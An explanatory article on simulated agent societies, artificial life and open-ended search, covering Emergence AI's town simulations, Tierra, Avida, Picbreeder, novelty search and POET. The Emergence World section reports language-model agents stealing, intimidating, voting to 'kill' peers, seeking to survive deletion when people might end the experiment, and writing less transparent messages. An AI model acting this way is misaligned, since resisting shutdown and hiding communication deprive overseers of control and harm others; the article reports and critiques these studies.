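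The groups settled on some names much more often than others, even where a single agent with no memory of past games showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it comes from the agents' interaction. They also found that a large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could convert the whole group.

Collective bias changes the odds that two isolated groups will settle on the same name. If pᵢ is the chance that a group settles on name i, two groups built on the same model match with probability Σ pᵢ². Suppose, for illustration, that one of ten names wins 55% of the time and each of the others 5%. The groups then match 32.5% of the time, compared with 10% if all names were equally likely. For two different models, with chances pᵢ and qᵢ, the probability is Σ pᵢqᵢ. If the second model is just as biased but towards another name, the groups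 match only 7.5% of the time, less often than if neither had any bias. Groups built on the same model may therefore match more often than chance would suggest, while groups built on different companies' models may match less often.

### Emergence World: one model or several

The best-known attempt to put different companies' models into one society comes from Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. Its May 2026 report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, run for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Everything else was meant to be the same, including the agents' roles, such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator.

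*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the study, describes how the towns work. Each agent kept a record of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships. It could use more than 120 tools, but many worked only in particular places. To vote, for example, an agent had to go to the town hall. A proposal needed 70% approval to pass. Agents had to keep earning energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception.

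| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | all ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | crimes still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | town ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | all agents died within seven days |
| Mixture | 352 | crimes levelled off when seven agents died |

The crime totals are hard to compare because they cover very different lengths of time. Gemini's town had 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's had 183 in about four, or roughly 46 a day in each. GPT-5-mini's town was peaceful, but its agents died because they did not do what they needed to survive.

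The mixed town had 352 crimes, well above the average of 217 for the four single-model towns, and crime there levelled off when most of the possible offenders were dead. This gives little support to Emergence AI's suggestion that a mixture of models may partly prevent runaway disorder, which it based on the mixed town's result falling in the middle of the range.

The Claude agents reportedly committed no crimes in their own town but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company calls this normative drift and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues conclude more broadly that an agent's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend, depends partly on the population around it.

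That conclusion is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiments, in which an agent's success depended on its partners. But the Claude agents may have already had a tendency to retaliate, rather than having learned from their neighbours. Agents in the Claude town never had to deal with thieves, and might have retaliated on the first day if they had met one. Returning a Claude agent that had started to steal to a town of peaceful Claude agents could help distinguish these explanations. The agent should keep stealing for a while if it had learned a norm, but stop if it was only reacting to thieves. The company does not report such a test.

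Some features of the design also make crime more likely or harder to interpret. The designers gave the agents ready-made tools for punching, intimidation and arson, so the agents did not have to invent these acts. The towns received live news and weather, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from cleanly attributing long-term behaviour to any single internal cause. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration several times with similar overall results, but the figures come from one run that it considers representative. It states that it is not making causal claims about the models.

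These populations also did not evolve. Agents died, and Akkil and colleagues say that a vote could create new ones, but survivors did not leave altered copies of themselves, and the computer did not use scores to choose which agents to copy. Any changes over the 15 days were in the agents' memories and surroundings, while the underlying models stayed the same.

Emergence AI released a second study in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that Emergence AI ran seven identical worlds for 16 days and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the other agents. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. According to HuffPost Greece's *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026),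 all the agents in a town ran on the same model, so the study did not repeat the comparison with a mixed town.

The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* says that agents running on GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and used a lot of jargon. Human observers found some of this hard to follow. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Private shorthand also arises without any such aim, as it did between the two agents in the picture game, whose codes were opaque even to them.

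Kim's method would help decide between these readings. Researchers could give messages from one town to agents from another, and to a fresh copy of the same model. If the fresh copy understood them easily, the agents would have drifted towards a style that comes naturally to the model. If it did not, the town would have developed its own convention, although that would not show that the agents intended to hide anything.

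## Has any simulated world kept evolving new things without end?

In Bejjani and colleagues' ecological simulation, agents learned to walk inland for food, and the population then changed little for another 1.8 million steps. Life on Earth, by contrast, has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. Artificial life researchers have tried for decades to get a computer to do the same. They call the goal open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and, by many definitions, more complex forms.

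### Tierra

The best-known early attempt was Tierra, a world of self-copying programs built by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counted a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. He skipped the origin of life and wrote the first organism by hand. He hoped its descendants would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major groups appeared suddenly.

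Almost any change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray designed a virtual computer with a language of 32 instructions that tolerates changes better. In Tierra, a jump instruction comes with a short pattern made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. The system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, rather than going to a numbered place in memory. For example, a jump marked 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which interact when their surfaces fit together.

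The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. The first organism used 80, and according to Ray (1995), 48 of those only marked twelve places in the code. The organism found its own beginning and end, obtained a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started again. The system divided processor time evenly among the organisms. According to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, a "reaper" made room for new organisms by removing the oldest ones or those that had made the most errors.

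An organism could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run code in any block. If a mutation deleted an organism's copying routine but left the jump to it, the search for the matching pattern continued into neighbouring memory and found another organism's routine, which the mutant then ran. The mutant was now a parasite, and it had less to copy because it was shorter than its host.

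Parasites of this kind did evolve, and so did hosts that were immune to them. Lehman and colleagues report that parasites then evolved ways around the immunity, and were followed by hyper-parasites, which stole the parasites' processor time. Ray had written only the code for self-copying. Everything else came from organisms adapting to one another, much as the hiders and seekers did in OpenAI's game, although Ray's world had no score.

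Ray described his Tierra communities as already showing open-ended evolution, but the later *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* holds that Tierra's creatures do not meet even Ray's own definition of life. *Models of Extinction* reports that the lifetimes of "species" in Tierra runs roughly follow a power law, with most types vanishing quickly and a few lasting very long. New types therefore kept replacing old ones, but such turnover can continue even when the new types are only variations on the same few ways of life.

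Ray responded by building a bigger world, Network Tierra, which spread the organisms over many computers and first ran between universities in 1997. He expected complexity to come mainly from interactions between species, as he thought it did in the Amazon rainforest.

### Avida and the steps to a complex function

Tierra inspired researchers at Caltech to create Avida in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida's rewards for logic operations to study how evolution can produce something too complex to appear in one step, a question that had troubled Darwin.

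Their test case was a function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction in Avida's language is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. An organism that performed a function ran faster by a factor of 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NAND operations the function requires. The factor was 2 for the two simplest functions and 32 for EQU. The first organism had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

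| What the environment rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |

The difference between 46% and 34% may be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions the team left unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary. But Lenski and colleagues conclude that some simpler functions had to be rewarded. Without rewarded intermediate steps, selection would have nothing to preserve until the whole function was in place.

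The team could also trace every ancestor, which is impossible with fossils. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 steps, counting only generations in which a child differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half. One of those two destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU.

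To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the ability disappeared. Across the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before the decisive one was harmful in five cases. In three of those, EQU depended on the harmful mutation, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded these lineages.

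EQU also reused older parts. In the population the team studied most closely, 35 of the organism's 60 instructions were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

Avida showed in unusual detail how evolution builds something complex, but its list of rewards ended at EQU. The same population could perform all nine functions by step 306 of 344. After that, its organisms could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently.

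### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Tierra and Avida each began with a human-written organism. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes and used no fitness function.

Their "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control a loop. The system pairs programs at random. As in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, it then joins the two programs, runs them as one and separates them, so running a program can rewrite it or its partner.

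To detect a takeover by self-copying programs, the team measured

high-order entropy = (entropy of the individual bytes) − (compressed size per byte)

In a random soup, both terms are close to 8 bits per byte, so the difference is near zero. When copies of one program fill the soup, individual bytes still vary, but the whole compresses to very little, and the difference rises sharply. The team ran 1,000 soups of each kind:

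| Type of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Standard, up to 16,000 rounds | 40% |
| The same length, without mutation and with a fixed schedule of pairings | about 50% |
| 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| 128 rounds, with one hand-written copier added at the start | 22% |

The short runs show that soups rarely contained a copier at the start. If a single copier takes over 22% of the time, a takeover rate of 0.3% means that at most about one soup in 70 started with one. Copiers also arose in the runs without mutation, so random changes to bytes were not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

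Members of the same Google team have since revised this. The 2024 experiment could detect only takeovers, so it could not separate the appearance of the first copier from its spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests individual programs by making them copy themselves over random bytes five times in a row. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one copier:

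| Source of programs | Programs tested per copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |

Blind sampling was about six times slower than the soup, but adjusting the mix of bytes made it about ten times faster. The researchers knew the language when they chose the mix, which gave random search some help. But with their best mix, random mutation beat the soup even when it changed only one byte in 200 per round, which is at the low end of what the soup itself does, so the advantage did not depend on replacing whole programs at once.

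In another set of runs, Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined copied pieces into longer or more deeply nested ones. Copiers still appeared but did not take over. These interactions are therefore necessary for copiers to spread, but not an especially good way to produce them.

Whether copiers emerged also depended on the language. With a variant of the language Forth, copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds, because a single byte in that variant can copy itself. With SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copiers emerged even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ copiers that the team wrote by hand spread quickly once added, but the shortest one it wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Programs that long are probably too rare to arise by chance.

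### Measuring evolutionary activity

A finite run cannot prove that evolution will never stop, so researchers look for trends. In one approach, they assume that a component that survives long, such as a gene, individual or species, is probably useful, and they check whether useful new components keep appearing.

The basic statistics, as de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, define them, are

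a(i, t) = number of time steps for which component i has existed so far, or 0 if it does not exist at time t

A(t) = Σ a(i, t), the total activity of all components

If A(t) keeps growing, the system passes the first test. This test is weak because A(t) also grows in a world where nothing happens. For example, ten genes that never disappear add 10 to A(t) at every step.

The next test therefore compares the real population with a "shadow" population. Each birth or death in the real population causes one in the shadow, but there it affects a component chosen at random. Components survive in the shadow only by luck, so subtracting its activity leaves the part that is due to selection:

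aᴺ(i, t) = (steps for which i has existed in the real population) − (steps for which i has existed in the shadow)

A component counts as significant when its aᴺ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative aᴺ. New activity is the sum of aᴺ over the components that have just become significant, divided by D, the number of components now present.

For example, suppose three genes for speed are present in the real population:

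| Gene | Steps in the real population | Steps in the shadow | aᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| speed 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| speed 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Total activity is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. After the correction, the total is 7 and the median is 3. The most negative value is −2, so a gene's value must be above 2 to be significant. If speed 3 passed that threshold long ago and speed 8 has just passed it, new activity is 3/3 = 1. If no other gene passes it at the next step, new activity drops to 0, even if all three genes survive.

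A system counts as open-ended if its corrected total and median activity keep growing and its new activity stays positive. In 1997, Mark Bedau and colleagues applied an earlier version of this test to the fossil record and to two artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs. Activity rose strongly in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds. Alastair Channon later reported open-ended trends in a program called Geb, one of very few artificial systems to have shown them.

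De Pinho and Sinapayen tested the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen had written. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, eat one another, and pass on traits such as speed, lifespan and the ability to sense certain prey. The researchers ran it 20 times for two million steps and treated each value of a trait as a gene. Total activity seemed to grow without bound in eight runs and to level off in four, and the other eight were unclear. But new activity was almost always zero in all 20 runs, and the corrected totals fell below zero.

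They conclude that the simulation does not appear to be open-ended, although it might if they counted species instead of genes. They judged the curves by eye, which matters for the eight unclear runs but hardly for the finding that new activity was absent every time.

### Definitions based on an observer or on information

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) summarises a definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, based on what an observer can predict. A system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable for the observer. They are novel if future products are harder to predict than present ones, and learnable if seeing the present ones helps the observer predict future ones. A repeating cycle is learnable but soon stops being novel, while pure noise is not learnable because past products don't help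 the observer predict later ones.

Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent could satisfy this definition without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward:

B(ρ) = smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the agent's action, and I(θ; A) for the information the action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average of B grow in proportion to time, so that the agent keeps needing and getting more useful information.

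A choice among eight levers fails this test. Three bits are enough to name any of the eight, so B can never exceed three bits, however long the agent plays. A choice among infinitely many unrelated levers also fails, because useful information grows only with the logarithm of time.

One environment that passes is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values average −1, but about one in six is positive. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Turning on switches at random loses points on average, but each positive switch the agent identifies raises its reward permanently, and there are always more to find.

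This definition is precise, but it only applies to worlds with a reward. Tierra and the soup of random bytes have none, so we can't use it to decide whether their evolution was open-ended. A world can also meet the definition by producing an endless supply of nearly identical switches, which is far from what Ray had in mind.

### Worlds selected for being different

A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells change according to the state of their neighbours. In Petri Dish neural cellular automata, several small neural networks supply the rules and compete for territory, each learning by gradient descent to occupy more cells. Without intervention, these worlds often freeze, turn into noise or end up with a single winner.

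Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, applied population-based training to 30 such worlds at once, replacing the lowest-scoring quarter every five rounds. The score was

F = N + D

where N is how far a world's behaviour lies from that of earlier worlds in an archive, and D is how different it looks from the other current worlds, as judged by a network trained on images.

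Over 500 rounds, the average score fell and then rose steadily. The team saw spirals, gliding shapes, and clusters that released small groups of cells that settled elsewhere. Worlds with fixed settings produced noise, and randomly chosen settings produced some regular cycles. In worlds with seven networks, several species coexisted in nearly every frame. Berdica and colleagues also measured an average effective complexity of 0.21, on a scale where both perfect order and pure noise score zero.

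The results support the claim that selection for difference prevents these worlds from collapsing. This is narrower than the researchers' description of the method as an engine of open-endedness. The method selects for a rising score. Its archive also has limited space, so a behaviour may count as new again once the archive has dropped it. The researchers describe the dynamics as settling into a stable regime. That regime is complex and active, but this is not evidence that its complexity keeps growing.

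### Language-model agents that leave notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, looks for open-endedness in culture. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 steps, and can use energy to have offspring, which inherit their personality traits with mutations. They can also leave text artifacts that other agents may read, change or destroy. Another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", studies the records without influencing the world. It scores each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 and works out which earlier artifacts each one built on.

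The team ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These four differ most clearly:

| Version | Average survival (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected food and offspring, and soon died out. In the standard version, artifacts changed from greetings and food reports to shared plans and rules for exchanging energy. The longest chain of artifacts building on one another averaged 175 links, compared with 102 in the version with plentiful food. Most artifacts had a novelty score of zero, and in the standard version only 0.4% scored above 3.

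*TerraLingua* argues that novelty alone is a poor sign of open-endedness, because noise is also novel. It also requires long lines of descent and rising complexity, and concludes that its simulated world supports open-ended cultural evolution by this standard.

The long chains are good evidence that agents built on earlier work. Comparing them with the version in which artifacts were invisible adds little, because agents cannot extend texts they cannot see. Populations in that version also survived longer on average than those in the standard one, so culture did not obviously help them survive. The novelty scores are relative to what already exists in the same run, and a first note that said only "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5. A rule for sharing energy counts as new by that standard, even though the human writing used to train the language model surely contained many such rules.

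### Why simulated worlds stall

One explanation is that the worlds are too small. This idea motivated Network Tierra, and de Pinho and Sinapayen list map size among the settings they would change. The simulations of Bejjani and colleagues give it only limited support, since little followed the discovery of mining even in the larger worlds.

Another explanation is that the world's physics is fixed. Programs in the random soup can rewrite themselves and their neighbours, but not the interpreter that runs them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with much earlier experiments by Nils Barricelli, in which the organisms' norms defined the rules of interaction. *TerraLingua* attributes the problem to "thin" worlds, whose objects have so little structure and meaning that later adaptations have little to build on. Its agents can put any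 idea into an artifact, which removes that limit, though the grid and the language model stay fixed.

Ray expected machine code to be rich enough because instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation and so should allow any level of complexity. SUBLEQ can also carry out any computation, yet not even a simple copier arose in it. Knowing what a language can express therefore doesn't help much in predicting what evolution will find in it.

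These worlds may also have too few niches, or ways to survive and reproduce. Avida rewarded nine functions, and organisms that performed all of them had no more rewarded functions to discover. Tierra's organisms created niches for one another, but every niche depended on copying and processor time. Some researchers therefore let the tasks change along with the agents, as in the POET system.

Where only copying counts, short and fast programs also tend to win. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention an older world, Coreworld, in which copiers of two instructions often took over, while a more complex copier that its researchers had added died out. In one of their own Forth worlds, very short copiers were the most stable. One of these lasted with only one instruction ever changing, and that change did not affect how it worked.

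These explanations are hard to test against one another because most simulated worlds are small and fixed and also have few niches. A fair test would change one of these properties at a time and use the same measure of open-endedness throughout.

It is unclear which measure to use. Researchers usually have to define in advance what counts as a component, but the most interesting novelty would be of a kind they had not thought of. The statistics in the Tree of Life Simulation count a speed of 41 as a new gene, just as they do a speed of 4, but have no category for a new sense or a new way of reproducing. Using a trained network to measure novelty avoids a fixed list but introduces the network's biases. Berdica and colleagues warn that their image network may favour what looks new in natural photographs.

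Geb passed the activity test, but de Pinho and Sinapayen write that no artificial system seems to have reached the open-endedness of life on Earth. If both statements are right, a world can pass the test and still lack most of what Ray hoped for.

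## How can a search find things it was not told to look for?

Berdica and colleagues kept their cellular automata from freezing by selecting for difference instead of for a goal. Much of the case for this kind of search comes from a website where people bred pictures.

### Picbreeder

Kenneth Stanley's research group at the University of Central Florida opened the website Picbreeder in 2007 (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked. The computer bred new images from these by mutation and crossover, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish a result, and anyone else could then "branch" it, or breed from it in a direction of their own.

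After three years, the site had more than 7,500 published images, and 88% of them were branches of earlier ones. Branching mattered because people who breed images usually tire after 10 to 20 generations. On average, a creator spent about 20 generations on a published image, but the image had 151 generations of evolution behind it, most of them the work of earlier users.

In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes how he found an image of a car while trying to breed more alien faces. He had branched an alien face that somebody else had bred, and in one of the offspring the eyes had moved down and turned into wheels. If he had wanted a car, he would never have started from the face, because it looked nothing like one. According to Stanley, most of the site's best images have similar histories.

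### How a small network draws a picture

The genome of a Picbreeder image is a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. For each pixel, the network takes the horizontal position, the vertical position and the distance from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve symmetric about zero.

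Here is an invented network for a black-and-white image, with x and y running from −1 to 1:

h = e^(−4x²)

brightness = sin(3h + 5y)

h is 0.37 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the right half of the picture mirrors the left. The sine adds bands from top to bottom. If a mutation changes the 3 to a 4, both halves change together, so one mutation can enlarge both eyes in a picture of a face.

An algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) makes these networks grow. It starts with very small networks, and those behind Picbreeder's first images had five connections and one node between input and output. Many mutations only alter a weight, but some add a connection or insert a new node. In the example, a node inserted after h would receive a symmetrical pattern, so its output would be symmetrical too, and the picture could gain detail without losing its basic layout. The networks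 behind published images had an average of about 50 nodes and 147 connections. NEAT also numbers each new part when it first appears, so that crossover can line up the matching parts of two parents.

Networks that grow by random selection draw structured patterns, but hardly ever anything recognisable. The users' choices made the difference.

### Making the same pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again with the same software. This time a computer selected the parents by how closely they resembled the target. The population was ten times as large as Picbreeder's, and each of the 20 runs per image could last 30,000 generations.

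| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The method of drawing cannot have caused the failures, because it had already produced every one of these images. A poor measure of resemblance is a more plausible cause, but the measure was good enough for 19 of 20 runs to succeed when the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only five weights to evolve. They also argue that a better measure would have made the results worse. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and an accurate measure of resemblance to a skull would have rejected all of them.

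This comparison favours the users, because they only had to end up with something they liked, while the computer had to reach one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley say that a person could hardly breed the skull again from scratch. The experiment shows that resemblance to the goal is a poor guide for this kind of evolution, but it does not show that having a goal is always harmful. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce the skull almost exactly, although its internal organisation was very different from that of the original network.

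### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, turned the lesson of Picbreeder into an algorithm that ignores the goal altogether. Novelty search works like an ordinary genetic algorithm with a different score:

1. The researcher chooses a behaviour description, a few numbers that summarise what an individual did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the place where it stood when time ran out.
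2. The computer tests each individual and compares its description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier individuals.
3. The individual's score is the average distance to the k most similar descriptions.
4. The highest scorers become parents. The most novel individuals also enter the archive, which discourages the search from returning to the same places.

As a formula, the score is

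ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest descriptions.

Suppose that k is 2, that the goal is at the point (4, 5), and that the archive holds two earlier robots that stopped at (3, 4) and (4, 3). Two new robots finish as follows:

| Robot | Stopped at | Distance to the goal | Distances to the two nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 6.4 | 5 and 5 | 5 |

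A fitness function based on distance to the goal would choose A. If a wall separates A from the goal, A is in a dead end, and its descendants will keep pushing against the wall. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive. Novelty search chooses B, which may have found the way round. Once B is in the archive, another robot that stops at (0, 0) scores only (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the search favours robots that stop somewhere new.

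Lehman and Stanley compared the two scores in mazes of this kind, using NEAT to evolve the robots' networks with each. In the easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and fitness-based search in three. Choosing parents at random succeeded in four, so selecting by distance to the goal did no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better than a conventional score in their second task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

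The maze search can reach the goal without being told to look for it because it describes behaviour with only two numbers, which give the place where an agent stops. The goal is one of those places, so a population that keeps stopping in new places will sooner or later stop at the goal. With a hundred numbers, a search could go on finding new behaviour indefinitely without finding anything useful.

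Stanley replies that searching for novelty finds behaviours in a useful order. Simple ones run out first, and after that a robot can do something new only by becoming more capable. For example, once a robot has crashed into every nearby wall, it has to learn to steer to do anything new. This is convincing for a maze, but in a large space the simple behaviours may never run out. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, warn of this problem in Lenia, a family of cellular automata with lifelike moving patterns. They expect a search for exploration alone to produce patterns that explode or fade away.

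### Keeping the best of every kind

One remedy is to look for many kinds of behaviour but demand quality within each kind. Researchers call this quality-diversity search. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015:

```
divide the possible behaviours into a grid of cells
test some random individuals and put each in its cell
repeat:
    pick an occupied cell at random
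    copy its occupant with a mutation
    test the copy for behaviour and for quality
    find the cell that matches its behaviour
    if that cell is empty, or its occupant is worse:
        put the copy there
```

Suppose the cells group walking robots by the share of time their feet touch the ground. A robot with 50% contact walks at 30 centimetres per second, and its mutated child has 25% contact and walks at 10. An ordinary genetic algorithm would probably discard the child. MAP-Elites keeps it if the 25% cell is empty, and replaces it only when the search finds a faster robot with 25% contact. The child's descendants may land in any cell, including the parent's, so a slow walker can be the ancestor of a fast one, just as the alien face was an ancestor of the car.

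Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used this method in 2015 to help a six-legged robot cope with damage. They described each gait by six numbers, the share of time each foot spent on the ground. With five levels per foot, the grid had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. Using a simulator, they filled most of the cells with the fastest gait they found for each.

The real robot then used the grid as a set of predictions. When it had lost a leg, for instance, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured how fast it moved. If the gait was slower than predicted, the robot lowered the prediction for that gait and similar ones, then tried the remaining gait with the highest prediction. It stopped when a gait was nearly as fast as the highest remaining prediction. This usually took less than two minutes, and the robot did not need to identify the damage. A search for only the fastest gait would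 have given it no alternatives to try.

One cell stood for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues recount that the team assumed it would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The elbow-walker also illustrates the most common objection to these methods, that somebody has to choose the behaviour description. The search can find gaits its designers did not expect, but it cannot add a dimension to the grid they gave it. The team measured contact at the feet because it expected the robot to walk on them. With a sensor at each elbow, the same gait would have gone into a different cell. A description based on energy use would have produced another collection of gaits, perhaps one less helpful to a robot with a missing leg.

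A computer can learn the description instead. Lorantos and Spector used a network to compress each Lenia pattern into a short list of numbers, and compared patterns by those numbers. They then ranked patterns by stability, by distance from the average, and by how few others were nearby. They compared this search with one that scored only stability, running each 50 times. The final patterns were 0.91% more varied and scored 1.06% lower on a measure of complexity, differences that are statistically significant but very small. The researchers interpret the lower complexity as a sign of more modular structure, but they did not measure modularity directly. Both searches used the learned description, so the experiment does not test how much learning it helps.

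### Letting the problems evolve too

New behaviour eventually runs out in a maze or on a flat floor. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley tried to avoid this in 2019 with POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in which the environments evolve along with the agents. The agents were simulated two-legged walkers, and the environments were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground.

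POET starts with one walker on an easy course and repeats three steps:

1. It mutates courses whose walkers are doing well. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the present walkers, and prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy, the method that shifts a network's weights towards the perturbations that scored well.
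3. It tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to move with one knee dragging. A copy was moved to a new course with small stumps, which it had to stand up to get over. When the copy returned to the flat course, it did better than the walker that had stayed there. More training on flat ground would probably have refined the knee-dragging gait, because a half-learned upright gait is slower.

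To test whether this detour was necessary, the team used the same evolution strategy to train new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved. These walkers failed, and some learned to stop in front of a wide gap because the penalty for standing still was smaller than the penalty for falling in. The team also tried a direct curriculum, which made an easy course gradually more like the target. This worked for some targets but not for the hardest ones.

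As with the skull, the comparison uses targets that the open-ended method had already reached. POET generated its own courses and discarded those its walkers could not handle. The test shows that solving other problems first can make some problems easier, but it doesn't show that POET could solve a course supplied by an engineer. The supply of new courses was also limited because the obstacles could differ in only a few ways, such as width and height. A 2020 version generated its landscapes with the same kind of network that Picbreeder used for images, which allowed far more variety.

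### Using a model to judge what is interesting

A larger supply of problems brings back the difficulty with novelty. A course with a gap two centimetres wider is new, but nobody would find it interesting. Researchers have therefore begun to use foundation models to judge which problems are interesting. These are large networks trained on so much text or so many images that they can serve many purposes.

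OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Cully and Clune presented in 2024, extends the idea behind POET. A language model proposes a new task based on earlier ones and writes the code for the simulated world and its reward. A model then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent learns the accepted tasks by reinforcement learning, and its successes and failures inform the next proposals. Because the worlds are programs, the designers don't have to list the possible obstacles in advance.

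Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its partners applied a similar idea to artificial life in a method called ASAL, the Automated Search for Artificial Life. It relies on a model that converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a cell lies close to the words "a cell". A researcher chooses a family of simulations, such as Lenia or Boids, a model of flocking birds, and ASAL searches its possible rules in one of three ways:

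- For a target, it looks for rules whose pictures lie close to a written description. With a sequence of descriptions, it found a rule that makes one cell split into two.
- For open-endedness, it looks for a simulation in which each new picture is far from all the earlier ones.
- For an overview, it collects simulations that are far from their nearest neighbours, which is novelty search with the model's numbers as the behaviour description.

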